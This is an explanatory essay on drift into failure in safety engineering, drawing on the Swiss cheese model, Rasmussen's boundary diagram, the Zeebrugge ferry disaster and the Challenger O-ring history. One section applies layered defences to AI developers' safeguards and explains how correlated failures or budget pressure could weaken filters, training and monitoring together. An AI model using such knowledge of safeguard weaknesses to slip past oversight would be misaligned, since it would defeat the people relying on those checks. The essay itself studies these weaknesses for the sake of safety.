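# Drift into failure and the objection that barrier models are static

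## Layers of defence and what it means for them to drift

Drift into failure is the slow movement of a system toward an accident through many small changes, each of which seemed reasonable to the people who made it. Safety researchers developed the idea in the 1990s and 2000s, mostly by studying accidents in organisations that had plenty of protection: a ferry company, a space agency, an air force and an airline. They kept finding long series of ordinary decisions behind each accident, rather than a single decision that explained it. Usually the defences themselves had gradually weakened, so this section begins with how defences work when they are effective.

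### Defence in depth

A family with a small child and a garden pool puts a fence around the pool, with a gate that closes and latches by itself. An alarm floats on the water and sounds when something falls in. An adult watches the garden. Any of these can fail, but the child comes to harm only if the gate, the alarm and the adult all fail on the same afternoon. Engineers call this arrangement defence in depth. Each layer is a barrier, which can be any device, procedure, check or oversight body meant to stop a hazard from causing harm.

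The principle of layered defence is most established in nuclear power. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International reprints the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's definition, which says that safety must not depend wholly on any single element of a plant's design, construction, maintenance or operation. The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, has a stricter requirement that there be consecutive levels of protection, each effective independently of the others, which would all have to fail before anyone was harmed.

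Independence is what makes the combined failure rate of several barriers so low. Suppose the gate, the alarm and the adult each fail on one afternoon in a hundred, and that a failure of one has no bearing on the others. Then the probability that all three fail on the same afternoon is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. A single gate that reliable would be hard to build and even harder to verify, since someone would have to watch it for millions of afternoons.

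The multiplication holds only under that assumption. Otherwise, the chance that all three fail is the chance that the gate fails, times the chance that the alarm fails *given that the gate has*, times the chance that the adult fails given both. Suppose the family holds a big garden party on one afternoon in a thousand. Someone props the gate open for the trays, someone switches the alarm off because guests are swimming, and every adult assumes that another adult is watching. If the barriers fail a little less often on other days, each still fails on about one afternoon in a hundred overall, and a record of any one barrier looks the same as before. But all three now fail together about once in a thousand afternoons, a thousand times more often than the first calculation predicted. The textbook *Nuclear Safety* acknowledges that complete independence of a reactor's barriers is an objective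 that engineers cannot always achieve in every conceivable accident.

### The Swiss cheese model

The psychologist James Reason gave the best-known picture of layered defences in *Human error* (2000), written for doctors. Each barrier is a slice of Swiss cheese, and its weaknesses are the holes. A hole in one slice does not normally matter, but an accident happens when the holes in many slices line up for a moment and a hazard passes through all of them.

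Larouzee and Le Coze, in *Good and bad reasons*, a history of the Swiss cheese model, trace it to an evening in 1987 when the nuclear engineer John Wreathall sketched overlapping planes on a paper napkin in a pub and Reason put holes in them. Rob Lee, an Australian air-safety official, suggested the comparison to Swiss cheese in the early 1990s. The model is more or less the nuclear engineer's idea of defence in depth, with the flaws drawn in. Reason's slices include alarms and automatic shutdowns, people such as surgeons, pilots and control-room operators, and written procedures. He adds that the holes, unlike those in real cheese, are always opening, closing and moving. In *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* (2005), the medical researcher Thomas Perneger writes that holes open and close at random, and that harm follows when they happen to align.

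Reason gives two sources for the holes. *Active failures* are unsafe acts (slips, lapses, mistakes and breaches of procedure) by people in direct contact with the system. They affect the defences directly and usually briefly, as when a grandfather forgets to switch the pool alarm back on after a swim. *Latent conditions* are weaknesses that lie unnoticed, sometimes for years, until they combine with other events. They come from designers, builders, procedure writers and senior managers. Some, like understaffing and time pressure, provoke errors. Others are themselves long-lasting holes, such as an alarm that nobody trusts or a procedure that nobody can follow. If the builder put the pool gate on the only path between the kitchen and the garden table, the family has a latent condition, because sooner or later somebody carrying a tray will prop the gate open. Wiegmann, Wood and colleagues set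 the theory out in four levels, with unsafe acts at the bottom and then their preconditions, supervision and the organisation above. The latent weaknesses are in the upper three.

Reason thought latent conditions were the better target because people can find and repair them before anything goes wrong, while the particular form of an active failure is hard to foresee.

He had earlier called these weaknesses latent *errors*. According to Larouzee and Le Coze, he changed the term on Wreathall's advice, because a decision can leave a weakness behind without having been an error. The builder, for example, had good reasons for putting the gate where he did. This distinction is already a good part of the idea of drift.

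Larouzee and Le Coze recount Perneger's survey of health professionals who regularly used the Swiss cheese model. Most understood a slice as a barrier and a hole as a failure, but few saw that a hole can stand for an unsafe act as well as a latent condition, and only half understood the arrow through the holes as a path toward an accident. So when an organisation says it follows the model, its staff may not all understand it in the same way.

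### Drift and local rationality

In the pool example, someone props the gate open with a flowerpot for an hour in June, while four adults stand by. By July it stays propped open all weekend. The alarm has sounded nine times for gusts of wind and never for a child, so the father switches it off on windy days, and later on days that might turn windy. The adult who used to sit beside the water now watches from the kitchen window, which overlooks most of the pool. No accident happens all summer, and in August the parents still believe they have three layers of protection, although all three have weakened.

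Sidney Dekker, the human factors researcher who named drift, describes it in *Why we need new accident models* (2004) as "a slow, incremental movement of systems operations towards the edge of their safety envelope". Safety researchers also call this edge the boundary of safe performance, the limit beyond which people may lose control of the hazard. Drift differs from bad luck in that it has a direction. The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen had already made this point in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997). He looked at court reports on several disasters, including Bhopal and Chernobyl, and argued that whole organisations had migrated toward the accident under pressure to cut costs. He denied that independent failures had merely coincided.

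The multiplication that makes layers attractive also magnifies their decline. If each of the three barriers goes from failing one time in a hundred to one time in ten, the chance that all three fail together rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, even if they remain fully independent. Whoever looks after the alarm sees only a modest decline, because the device still works nine times out of ten. The other layers also hide the change because, as Rasmussen notes, when several defences back each other up, a breach of one has no immediate visible effect. For example, an open gate leads to no accident when the adult is watching.

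*Local rationality* is the reasonableness of a decision given what its maker knew, wanted and was asked to do at the time. Switching off an alarm that has given nine false warnings is locally rational for a man who wants a quiet lunch and believes his sister is at the window. It would look different to him if he knew she had gone to answer the telephone. Calling a decision locally rational helps explain it but does not excuse it, and a court could still find it negligent. The concept helps investigators look for the information, goals and instructions that made the decision seem sensible, rather than end the inquiry with a verdict of carelessness.

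### What drift is not

A sudden breakdown happens at a specific time. If a gate's latch spring snaps on Tuesday, anyone who then tries the gate will notice. Drift may well end in a breakdown. In Dekker's main case, a worn part in an airliner's tail gave way, but he locates the failure in how the organisations around the aircraft had adapted over decades, and treats the broken part as the last event in that history.

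Sabotage requires someone who wants to cause harm. Reason's classification of unsafe acts, as Larouzee and Le Coze present it, separates errors from violations, which are deliberate departures from a rule. Violations include sabotage as well as the shortcuts people take out of habit or because their equipment leaves them no better way. Drift involves plenty of shortcuts but no wish to harm, and it can happen without anyone breaking a rule. Dekker insists that in the airline case nobody violated a rule and that the regulator agreed to the changes in inspection.

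An open decision to accept more risk is harder to distinguish from drift. Suppose the parents sit down in spring, agree that the child now swims well enough, and take the fence away. They may be wrong, but they have compared all of the old protection with all of the new, and a grandmother who disagrees knows what to object to. Nobody made that comparison about the flowerpot. But drift can also consist of open decisions. A committee can discuss, approve and minute every step without anyone deciding on the total change. The test is whether someone responsible for the total risk looked at the total change, recognised it as a change in risk, and accepted it.

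Not every relaxation leads toward an accident. Some margins are wider than they need to be, and trimming them doesn't reduce safety. Dekker makes the stronger claim that all open systems are "continually adrift inside their safety envelopes", which would make drift the permanent condition of working organisations and an accident only one possible outcome. People inside an organisation have trouble telling harmless trimming from dangerous trimming, since they rarely know where the boundary is.

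### Four accounts

Four accounts of drift recur in the literature. Two are Rasmussen's and Dekker's, and the others are by Diane Vaughan, a sociologist who studied NASA, and Scott Snook, a US Army officer who studied a case of soldiers killed by their own side. The accounts overlap a good deal, and Dekker cites the other three, but they differ on what drifts.

| Author | Year | Original case | What moves |
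|---|---|---|---|
| Rasmussen | 1997 | Capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge, 1987 | Work moves toward the boundary of safe performance |
| Vaughan | 1996 | Launch of the space shuttle Challenger, 1986 | The definition of acceptable risk moves |
| Snook | 2000 | US fighters' shooting down of two US helicopters over northern Iraq, 1994 | Daily practice moves away from written rules |
| Dekker | 2004 and 2011 | Crash of Alaska Airlines Flight 261, 2000 | The organisations that protect the system move too |

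These differences affect what an audit can detect. An auditor who compares daily practice with the rulebook should catch the drift Snook describes, but would pass an organisation in the state Vaughan describes, because its standard has changed along with its practice. If Dekker is right, the auditor's own view of what is acceptable may have shifted too.

### The static objection, and why AI developers have a stake in it

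Dekker and other critics argue that barrier models, especially the Swiss cheese model, show the holes in a system's defences but not how they form. They say an analyst using such a model can list every weakness after an accident and still be unable to explain how the weaknesses grew or why nobody noticed them growing.

A fault of that kind would matter beyond the drawing because, according to *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* (2025), the assumptions in an accident model shape the procedure investigators follow, and through it what they find. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a review of research with advisers from 30 countries, describes defence in depth as the strategy that AI developers are adopting, and illustrates it with a Swiss cheese diagram. The slices are safeguards on an AI system or its development. Training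 makes the model less inclined to produce harmful material, filters check its inputs and outputs, and monitoring continues after release. The last slice is society's own ability to resist and recover from harm. According to the caption, all current techniques for managing AI risk are flawed, so the case for protection depends on layering them.

As with the pool, how much protection the layers give depends on whether they fail separately. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, note that both Google DeepMind and OpenAI invoke defence in depth, and they use an extreme case to show why independence matters. If ten safety techniques each fail one time in ten and their failures are independent, all ten will fail together one time in ten billion. If their failures coincide perfectly, all ten will fail together one time in ten, and a developer would do better with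 a single technique that fails one time in a hundred. Dung and Mai then compared seven techniques, most of them training methods, against seven conditions under which a technique might fail, and tentatively concluded that many of these conditions could make several techniques fail. Their analysis is theoretical and leaves out monitoring and safety testing, so it gives no estimate for a developer's full set of safeguards.

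One of their seven conditions, low willingness to pay a "safety tax", bears directly on drift. The tax is the money or performance given up to make a system safe. A developer can build a filter, a test and a monitoring team that are technically separate, then fund all three from one budget under one release schedule. Pressure on that budget pushes every layer in the same direction. Barriers that were independent when installed would then weaken together, as the family's did over the summer, and a diagram from the first day would still show three intact slices.

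Some technical writers have started to ask for more than a stack of safeguards. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), which is about AI systems that learn to predict how their surroundings will respond to their actions, recommends that safeguards draw on partly independent observations, models and authority, so that one corrupted sensor or belief cannot defeat every layer. It also recommends checking at each update whether the assumptions behind earlier safeguards still hold.

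## How cost and workload push work toward the limit of safety

All three of the pool family's barriers weakened over the summer. If people changed their habits at random, some of the changes should have been improvements. In 1997 Rasmussen proposed an explanation for why such changes so often go in one direction, and summarized it in a diagram of limits and pressures.

### The space of possible ways to work

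Every job leaves some choice to the people who do it. A ferry's crew must load the cars, close the doors and leave on time, but they can vary the order, the pace and the number of people on each task. Rasmussen calls the set of all such ways of doing a job the space of possibilities. People search this space as they work, trying slightly different methods and keeping the ones that suit them. They judge a method by how tiring it is, what it costs, how likely it is to fail and, Rasmussen adds, the joy of exploring.

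Written rules narrow the space of possible actions but don't settle every choice. The writer of an instruction usually has one task in mind, while the worker has several going at once. Rasmussen notes that even nuclear plant operators repeatedly modify their instructions, and that civil servants can strike simply by following the rules. He therefore wants to explain what steers people's choices within that space, rather than why they depart from the rules.

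Three boundaries enclose the space in which an organisation operates. Beyond the boundary of economic failure, the organisation loses too much money to carry on. Beyond the boundary of unacceptable workload, the staff cannot or will not do what the job demands. The third is the boundary of safe performance, which Rasmussen labels the boundary of functionally acceptable performance. In *Going solid*, Cook and Rasmussen (2005) apply the same model to hospitals and call an organisation's current position in the space its operating point.

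According to *Transgressing the boundaries* (2021), a Surfing Complexity blog post on the diagram, only the safety boundary relates to accidents, and organisations generally cannot reach the other two because the pressure away from them is so strong. This goes a bit far, since companies do go bankrupt and nurses do resign. But people usually get some warning of those outcomes. A manager sees the accounts every month, and a deckhand knows by the end of a shift how tired he is, but neither is regularly told how much safety margin is left.

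### Two gradients and a random movement

Rasmussen's diagram has two gradients, which are steady pressures that make changes in one direction more likely than in others. Management supplies a cost gradient, which pushes work away from economic failure, and workers find an effort gradient for themselves, which pushes work away from exhaustion. Either one alone might only shift the burden between the company and its staff, but together they push work toward the safety boundary.

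Suppose a ferry company wants one more crossing a day from the same crew, and the crew doesn't want to work harder. The two sides disagree about workload, but they can both accept dropping a step that takes time and rarely matters, such as a second check of the doors. The company gets its crossing and the crew works no harder than before, but the safety margin shrinks slightly, and neither side can see that it has.

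These pressures give a direction to variations in work that would otherwise be close to random. When a lorry arrives late or a crew member falls ill, people do the job a little differently that day. Rasmussen likens such local variations to the Brownian movement of molecules in a gas. Because people tend to repeat the variations that save money or effort, the operating point migrates toward the safety boundary, although nobody intends it to. If work then crosses the boundary and people cannot bring it back, an accident may follow.

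Rasmussen wanted safety researchers to describe work by its boundaries and gradients rather than by a list of errors, much as a physicist can describe how a gas will spread without following any single molecule. This is awkward for accident investigators because, he argues, if an extra safety measure had prevented the particular slip that set off an accident, some other slip would very likely have set one off at another time.

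Cook and Rasmussen describe safety in hospitals as changing, often over short periods. Hospital departments used to depend on each other only loosely, which helped them absorb short surges in demand. Modern management techniques and information systems have since allowed hospitals to cut inefficiency. A spare bed is inefficient on most nights, but it lets a ward take in a sudden group of patients. A manager who removes it in response to pressure to cut costs breaks no rule and does nothing that an investigator would normally call an error.

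### Safety campaigns and the error margin

Rasmussen draws another line just inside the safety boundary to mark where people perceive the boundary to be, and he labels the gap between the two lines the error margin. Surfing Complexity attributes the extra line to uncertainty, since nobody knows exactly where the real boundary lies. Rasmussen also connects the line with campaigns for "safety culture", which push against the cost and effort gradients, creating a *counter gradient*. He thinks such campaigns can maintain the margin only as long as they continue, because the pressures they oppose are part of everyday work.

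Suppose, for illustration, that work starts 10 units inside the real boundary and small economies use up 0.1 units a week, so the margin lasts 100 weeks. If a safety campaign halves the loss for the first 52 weeks, 7.4 units remain when it ends. At the old rate, these last another 74 weeks, so the year-long campaign extends the margin by 26 weeks, to 126. A permanent campaign of the same strength would extend it to 200 weeks. To keep the margin from shrinking at all, the campaign's counter gradient would have to be as strong as the pressures it opposes.

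The calculation assumes that practice worsens smoothly, but Rasmussen describes its movement as Brownian, and so irregular. Suppose instead that practice in any week is equally likely to lie anywhere within 2 units either side of the trend, independently of other weeks. For the first 80 weeks, practice cannot cross the boundary. In week 81 the trend is 1.9 units from the boundary and the chance of crossing is 2.5%, which then rises by 2.5 percentage points each week. By week 87 an organisation is more likely than not to have crossed, and only about 3 in 1,000 would get through week 99 without crossing.

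Week-to-week variation makes an operation cross the limit of safety sooner, because one bad enough week is sufficient and good weeks do not cancel it. A ferry that operates unusually safely in week 86 is no less likely to capsize in week 87, and if it does capsize, a good week 88 cannot undo that.

The swing that ends in an accident in week 87 may be no larger than one in week 20 that nobody noticed. Rasmussen makes the same point about real accidents. He thinks a quite normal variation in somebody's behaviour can trigger an accident once many people's ordinary efforts have prepared the way for it. Rasmussen and Svedung (2000) add in *Proactive Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* that investigators will then very likely call that last variation the root cause.

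### Why redundant barriers decay

In *Critical Issues in Industrial Risk Management*, written soon after the stock market crash of October 1987, Rasmussen calls defence in depth a fallacy unless managers take special precautions. He argues that people learn from mistakes when they can see the effects. Drivers survive the Paris rush hour, he writes, because a slip has an immediate visible effect and they can correct it. Where barriers back each other up, as around the family's pool, a breach of one still leaves the others, so a single slip has no such effect and the person who made it cannot learn from it.

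A maintenance worker who leaves a backup pump disconnected after a repair will see the plant run exactly as it did the day before. If the repair went faster that way, he has saved time and learned that the shortcut is harmless, which is true only as long as the main pump works.

Whether the shortcut stays harmless also depends on other people. Rasmussen points out in the 1997 paper that one person's boundary of safe behaviour shifts with the breaches that others have made elsewhere. Leaving the backup disconnected for an afternoon may be safe if the main pump is sound, but dangerous if another department has just postponed the main pump's overhaul. The maintenance worker's actions could be the same in both cases, so watching his own work more carefully would not show him whether he had crossed the boundary.

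From these two points Rasmussen concludes that redundant defences are likely to degenerate systematically over time when pressure to cut costs dominates. The cost pressure matters because, without it, a breach that nobody can see might stay rare. The cost and workload gradients give people a reason to repeat the breach, and redundancy removes the experience that would have discouraged them.

In *Critical Issues*, Rasmussen expects more benefit from shortening how long such hidden errors last than from making them rarer. Simple arithmetic supports this. If someone switches an alarm off once a month and back on a day later, it is off about 3% of the time. If they leave it off for a week each time, it is off about 23% of the time, even though the mistake is no more frequent. The longer a breach lasts, the more likely it is to overlap with a breach of another barrier.

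Managers can therefore act on the decay by testing each barrier separately instead of waiting for the whole system to respond. Rasmussen notes that the safety calculations for nuclear plants already assume that operators can and will check how often each defence fails. But the tests take time and money, so the same cost and workload gradients act on them. He also complains that analysts do not write risk analyses for use in operations. A manager planning next month's maintenance may therefore have no practical way to find out which assumptions the plant's safety depends on.

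Smooth production is a poor substitute for such tests. Rasmussen quotes the Atomic Industrial Forum, a nuclear trade body, which argued in 1986 that a plant's availability is an indirect measure of its safety because equipment in bad condition tends to interrupt production. He accepts that smooth running is necessary for safety but not that it is sufficient. A plant can produce at full capacity with a backup pump disconnected. He expects separate safety departments to have the same problem, since a successful one has no visible results and will be among the first to be cut when the organisation comes under economic pressure.

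### How separate departments prepared the Zeebrugge disaster

The car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized in March 1987, minutes after leaving the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open, and 193 people died. Rasmussen looked beyond the open doors and drew a tree of the decisions that had led up to the capsizing, sorted under six activities: vessel design, harbour design, cargo management, passenger management, traffic scheduling and vessel operation.

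Some of Rasmussen's entries concern the ship's stability. They include the weight of equipment the shipyard had added, the designers' stability analysis, the truck companies' routine overloading and the excess passengers. The other entries, which concern how the ship docked and left, include the different berths at Calais and Zeebrugge, the company's standing orders, time pressure from operations management, the *Herald*'s transfer to Zeebrugge, the captain's planning and the crew's working patterns. The docking procedure had changed, and the crew relied on what Rasmussen calls unsafe heuristics, or rules of thumb.

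How many extra passengers a ferry can safely carry depends on how much its lorries weigh. To judge this, a booking clerk would have to know that the lorries were overweight and that the shipyard had added equipment, but lorry companies and shipyards do not report to booking clerks. Rasmussen and Svedung observe that the daily activities of such people may be unconnected, and that only the accident links them into a pattern. They therefore look for every organisation that helped create the conditions for an accident, whether or not it broke a rule.

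Rasmussen notes on the diagram that an analyst can easily identify the possible combinations after the accident, while people in separate departments will very likely miss the overall pattern. This is a fair warning against hindsight, and it applies to his own diagram, which he drew after the accident. The diagram has no dates or quantities. It gives good support to the claim that separate people prepared the disaster between them, but much less to the claim that their practices had been getting steadily worse. Evidence for that would include, for example, how passenger numbers and lorry weights had changed from year to year.

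The role of cost is also partly a matter of interpretation. Rasmussen describes decision makers in different parts of a shipping company, all trying to be cost-effective, but shipyards, truck companies and berth designers are outside the company. Time pressure is the only entry in the tree that is plainly commercial. There may have been commercial motives behind the others too, but the tree does not establish them.

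### A simulation of the diagram

Rasmussen's diagram has arrows but no equations. Morrison and Wears turned it into a system dynamics model in *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem*, presented at a conference in July 2017 and published in *Cognition, Technology and Work* in 2021. System dynamics simulates quantities that build up or run down over time, where the level of one quantity affects how fast another changes. A feedback loop is a chain of these effects that leads back to the quantity where it started.

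In Morrison and Wears' model, pressure on a safety system to improve its performance makes the boundary of acceptable performance itself drift. This can lead an organisation into "flirting with the margin", where it operates at very high risk of catastrophic failure. The boundary that drifts is presumably the one people accept, since cutting a ferry operator's budget does not change the angle at which its ferries capsize. The simpler picture, in which work moves toward a fixed limit, leaves out that people whose idea of the limit has moved will feel as safe as they did before.

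Suppose, in the invented example, that each week without an accident makes managers slightly more confident, so that the weekly loss starts at 0.1 units and grows by 1% a week. With this feedback, the 10 units last only about 70 weeks instead of 100, even though nobody has put any new pressure on the work. A manager who looked only at the accident record would see no sign of the loss until the units ran out.

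Morrison and Wears report that their simulations faithfully reproduced the behaviour Rasmussen and others had described, in a variety of scenarios, and that further experiments suggested some ways to make systems safer. This is useful because contradictions in a verbal theory can go unnoticed, and writing the theory as equations forces the modeller to specify what affects what. The simulations show that pressures like those Rasmussen described can produce the drift he described. But because the modellers built those pressures in, the simulations cannot establish how strong they are in a real ferry company, or whether its managers would respond to a long quiet period with more confidence or with new inspections.

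### What is hard to measure

The worked example began 10 units from the boundary, but no manager of a real organisation could state that distance with confidence. Crossing the boundary is the surest way to find it, but that shows an investigator only where it lay that day, given the breaches other people had made. Rasmussen thinks engineers can work out the conditions for safe operation in tightly structured systems such as power plants, where the equipment limits the ways an accident can unfold. For looser kinds of work, he calls the task "still a research issue". Even for industrial plants, *Critical Issues* describes identifying hazards as an art that depends on the analyst's experience and creativity.

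Written limits are only a partial solution, because the assumptions behind them can be wrong. Anyone can count the passengers on a ferry and compare the total with the number on its certificate, but that number is based on assumptions about the ship's weight and cargo. If the lorries are heavier than assumed, the ship may be unsafe even when it carries a legal number of passengers.

The distance to the boundary has no natural unit either. One crew checks the doors less often and another takes on heavier lorries. Both have probably moved closer to the boundary, but a manager has no common scale for judging which has moved further, or whether more careful loading would make up for fewer checks. The diagram shows only two dimensions, while the space it represents has one for each way the work can vary.

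The gradients can be hard to measure. An accountant can put a figure on a budget cut, but much of what guides people is, in Rasmussen's words, "implicit in company or local work practice". A crew may all behave as if leaving five minutes late were worse than skipping a check, without anyone ever having said so. A researcher could infer the pressure from what they do, but if the only evidence of a gradient is the movement it is supposed to explain, the explanation is circular. The researcher needs a separate measure of the pressure, such as staffing levels or the penalties for delay, taken before the practice changes.

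The theory is hard to test because Rasmussen says that work will "very likely" migrate under strong gradients but gives no rate. An organisation that has had no accident for twenty years might have a strong counter gradient, might have a very wide margin, or might be about to have an accident. Without measurements, the diagram is compatible with all three possibilities.

### Visible boundaries instead of wider margins

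Rasmussen doubts that designers can compensate for so much uncertainty about the boundary by widening the safety margin, at least for long. He expects people to adapt and use up the extra room, and cites radar and anti-lock car brakes as examples. A captain with radar can sail faster in fog, so the improvement may go into speed and leave the accident rate roughly where it was.

A new design that moves the boundary outward can even make things worse if it also makes the loss of control more sudden. Rasmussen is concerned with what he calls the recovery zone, where people have begun to lose control but can still regain it. People who have adapted to the wider margin will have less chance to recover when they reach its edge if control is lost more suddenly there. David Woods, a safety researcher who has worked on aviation, emphasizes this part of the problem more than Rasmussen does. Surfing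 Complexity explains that Woods thinks pressure to be faster and cheaper also makes systems brittle, so that they perform badly as they approach their limits.

Rasmussen's preferred remedy is to identify the boundary, make it visible to the people whose work approaches it, and give them the chance to learn to cope there. He argues that working close to a known boundary may be safer than requiring an excessive margin, because excessive margins are likely to deteriorate unpredictably under pressure. It may also be cheaper. In *Critical Issues* he compares it favourably with "blind" operation based on fixed and over-cautious safety factors. So a company under cost pressure has some reason to want visible boundaries, but no such reason to keep idle capacity.

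Rasmussen and Svedung explain the idea by comparing an artillery shell with a homing missile. A gunner must predict the wind and the target's movement before firing and cannot correct the shell's course afterwards, while the missile keeps adjusting its course to the target's position. Like the shell, a margin that designers set at the start relies on prediction. A visible boundary lets people correct their course, provided someone keeps measuring their distance from it.

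In the invented example, suppose people can see the margin and become more careful as it shrinks, so that each week they use up 1% of whatever is left. The first week's loss is still 0.1 units, but after 100 weeks, when a steady loss at that rate would have used up the whole margin, about 3.7 units remain. The margin would keep shrinking more and more slowly, reaching 2 units by about week 160. From then on, ordinary variation of up to 2 units could again carry the work over the boundary.

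Rasmussen and Svedung's strategy therefore also includes counteracting the pressures that drive decision makers toward the boundary. The case for relying on visibility alone is weakest here, because a manager who can see exactly how much margin is left might use all of it, leaving no allowance for a bad week. Rasmussen recognises that information is not enough, and asks whether managers are also prepared to put adequate resources into maintaining the defences. A display cannot make them willing to do so, but it can at least let other people who have access to it see when a manager is using up the margin.

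## How warning signs come to be accepted as normal

In the early 1980s NASA had something close to the visible margin that Rasmussen recommended. After each space shuttle flight, crews recovered the two solid-fuel boosters from the sea. Engineers then took the joints apart and measured the damage to the rubber seals in thousandths of an inch. They knew from laboratory tests how much damage a seal could survive. On 28 January 1986 a seal failed anyway, and the shuttle *Challenger* broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard.

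In her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*, Diane Vaughan explains that NASA's idea of acceptable damage had shifted. She calls this *normalization of deviance*, a process in which people gradually come to accept departures from expected performance as normal. The cycle starts when a part behaves in a way its designers did not expect. Engineers analyse the anomaly and judge the risk acceptable. The next flight returns safely, which seems to confirm their judgement, and it becomes the baseline for the next anomaly. If the damage is slightly worse next time, the engineers see a small step beyond what they have already accepted, although it may be far from the original design. In *System Effects*, Vaughan adds that newcomers who question the practice may go along with it once they learn the reasoning behind it.

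### The O-ring record

Each shuttle booster was a stack of steel segments. Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a secondary, sealed each joint between segments, called a field joint, with a layer of putty to keep hot gas away from them. A similar joint held the nozzle. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, chaired by William Rogers, reported in 1986 that neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had expected hot gas to touch the rings.

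The first warning sign came in a 1977 test, when pressure opened the joint instead of closing it more tightly as the designers had expected. This meant the secondary ring might lose contact with the metal. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". Thiokol's engineers did not think the effect would cause serious trouble, and the design stayed the same. Four later flights show how the standard for what was acceptable changed.

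| Flight | Launch | Damage to the O-rings | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| STS-2 | November 1981 | One primary ring eroded by 0.053 inches | Managers did not raise it at the top-level review for the next flight |
| 41-B | February 1984 | Two primary rings eroded, one by up to 0.050 inches | Managers accepted that later flights might have some erosion |
| 51-C | January 1985 | Hot gas passed primary rings in both boosters, and heat reached a secondary ring for the first time | Thiokol called the condition undesirable but acceptable |
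| 51-B | April 1985 | A primary ring in a nozzle joint never sealed and lost 0.171 inches, and the secondary lost 0.032 inches | Marshall imposed a formal launch constraint, then waived it for six flights in a row |

The response to 41-B is the clearest example of the cycle. Thiokol calculated that a jet of hot gas could remove at most 0.090 inches from a ring, and a test ring with 0.095 inches missing had still held pressure. On that basis, managers approved the next flight. Its rings eroded somewhat too, but the crew returned safely. From then on, a ring that lost less than 0.090 inches counted as performing as predicted, although the original design had allowed for no loss.

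The size of the margin depended on which numbers people compared. The test figure of 0.095 inches is about 5% above the predicted maximum. But Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, told the Commission that he had a margin of two and a half. He had divided 0.125 inches, a cut that a ring had survived in other tests, by 0.053 inches, the worst erosion so far in a field joint. He therefore left out the predicted maximum and the nozzle joints.

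The damage on 51-B exceeded all of these limits. NASA and Thiokol blamed the leak check, in which technicians pumped air into the joint before launch to confirm that the rings sealed. They reasoned that at 100 pounds per square inch the putty could hide a ring that was not sealing, so they raised the pressure in the nozzle joint to 200. Both organisations knew that a higher-pressure check blew more holes in the putty and that hot gas reached the rings through such holes. Testing one barrier, the rings, therefore damaged another, the putty. Nozzle rings were damaged on 12% of flights when the check used 50 pounds, 56% at 100 and 88% at 200.

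Erosion depth was also the wrong thing to watch. It indicates how well a ring survives once it has sealed, but a cold, stiff ring may not seal in time. In 1985 Thiokol measured how well a ring followed the metal as the joint opened. At 100°F the ring kept contact. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers ended the test. In a real joint the ring has to seal within a fraction of a second of ignition. *Challenger*'s joints were at about 31°F. NASA could see its margin in inches of erosion, but the launch crossed a limit that depended on temperature and time, so Rasmussen's remedy works only if people know which limit to display.

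### Mixed, weak and routine signals

Vaughan argues that the signals reached the engineers one at a time and were mixed, weak or routine, so they did not see the series of clear warnings that the record shows to a reader who knows the outcome.

A signal is mixed when good news follows bad. After STS-2 the field joints came back undamaged for two years, and two flights in a row in late 1984 had no O-ring damage anywhere. Each clean flight suggested that the engineers had understood the problem or fixed it. The first erosion found in a field joint was also the deepest ever found in one, so tracking depth in those joints would have shown no upward trend. But damage did become more frequent and take more forms.

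The damage on 51-C was a weak signal in Vaughan's sense because its circumstances seemed too unusual to recur, although a colder launch came one year later. Thiokol suggested that cold had made the leak of hot gas more likely, but it also noted that the flight had followed the worst temperature change in Florida's history.

By the summer of 1985, damage to the nozzle O-rings was routine, and engineers treated a familiar pattern of erosion as a sign that the booster was working as predicted. The shuttle was an experimental vehicle, and many of its other parts also behaved unexpectedly on every mission, which encouraged this attitude. The engineers had to pick out the O-ring problem from all the others, which an investigator who reads the O-ring file after the accident does not have to do.

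### The culture of production

NASA kept flying even though it did not understand the joint. Vaughan attributes this to what she calls the *culture of production*, in which engineers as well as managers treated compromises between cost, schedule and safety as an ordinary part of the job. *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, a summary of her book by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, quotes her description of such compromises as "normal and non-deviant".

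She traces this culture to decisions made outside the agency. During the Apollo programme NASA had a purely technical culture, but later governments gave it ambitious goals and too little money. It had to win its budget from Congress every year, and keeping to the launch schedule helped it do so. It declared the shuttle operational after only four flights. Cost had already influenced the choice of booster in 1973, when NASA picked Thiokol, the lowest bidder, even though its evaluators had ranked the company last of four on design, development and verification.

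NASA halted flights for dangers it considered clear, such as a cracked fuel duct in a main engine, but the danger from the O-rings never seemed clear enough. Studying an ambiguous problem thoroughly takes time and money, and a tight schedule tends to delay work on problems the vehicle appears to tolerate. In April 1984 headquarters ordered a formal review of how the joints sealed. The final answer came in August 1985, after nine more shuttle flights. Two months later Robert Ebeling, a Thiokol manager, opened a report on the company's seal task force with the word "HELP!" He complained that only eight to ten engineers were really committed to the task force, while other departments resisted or were busy.

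In Vaughan's account, Rasmussen's cost gradient also affects what people find out, because the research that might have shown the danger cost money. She adds that NASA's respect for procedure made matters worse, because people who had followed every rule felt they had done everything possible for safety.

### How four reviews passed on one judgement

NASA had a barrier meant to catch bad judgements of this kind. Before every launch, the Flight Readiness Review examined each part of the shuttle at four levels. Contractors certified their own equipment in writing at Level IV. Project managers at NASA's centres reviewed it at Level III, the shuttle programme manager at Level II, and senior headquarters officials at Level I, about two weeks before launch. Vaughan describes the process as adversarial and open to all, yet reviewers repeatedly approved flying with damaged O-rings.

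She attributes this to *structural secrecy*, the way an organisation's structure hides the seriousness of a problem from those who oversee it. The upper levels had no tests of their own and relied on the project engineers' analysis, which each level condensed for the next. In February 1985, after the cold flight, Mulloy took an 18-page analysis to the review at Marshall that included temperature among its concerns. At the Level I review nine days later, the O-rings had a single page. It did not mention temperature and called the risk acceptable, partly because of "redundancy", even though NASA had officially stopped counting the secondary ring as a reliable backup in December 1982.

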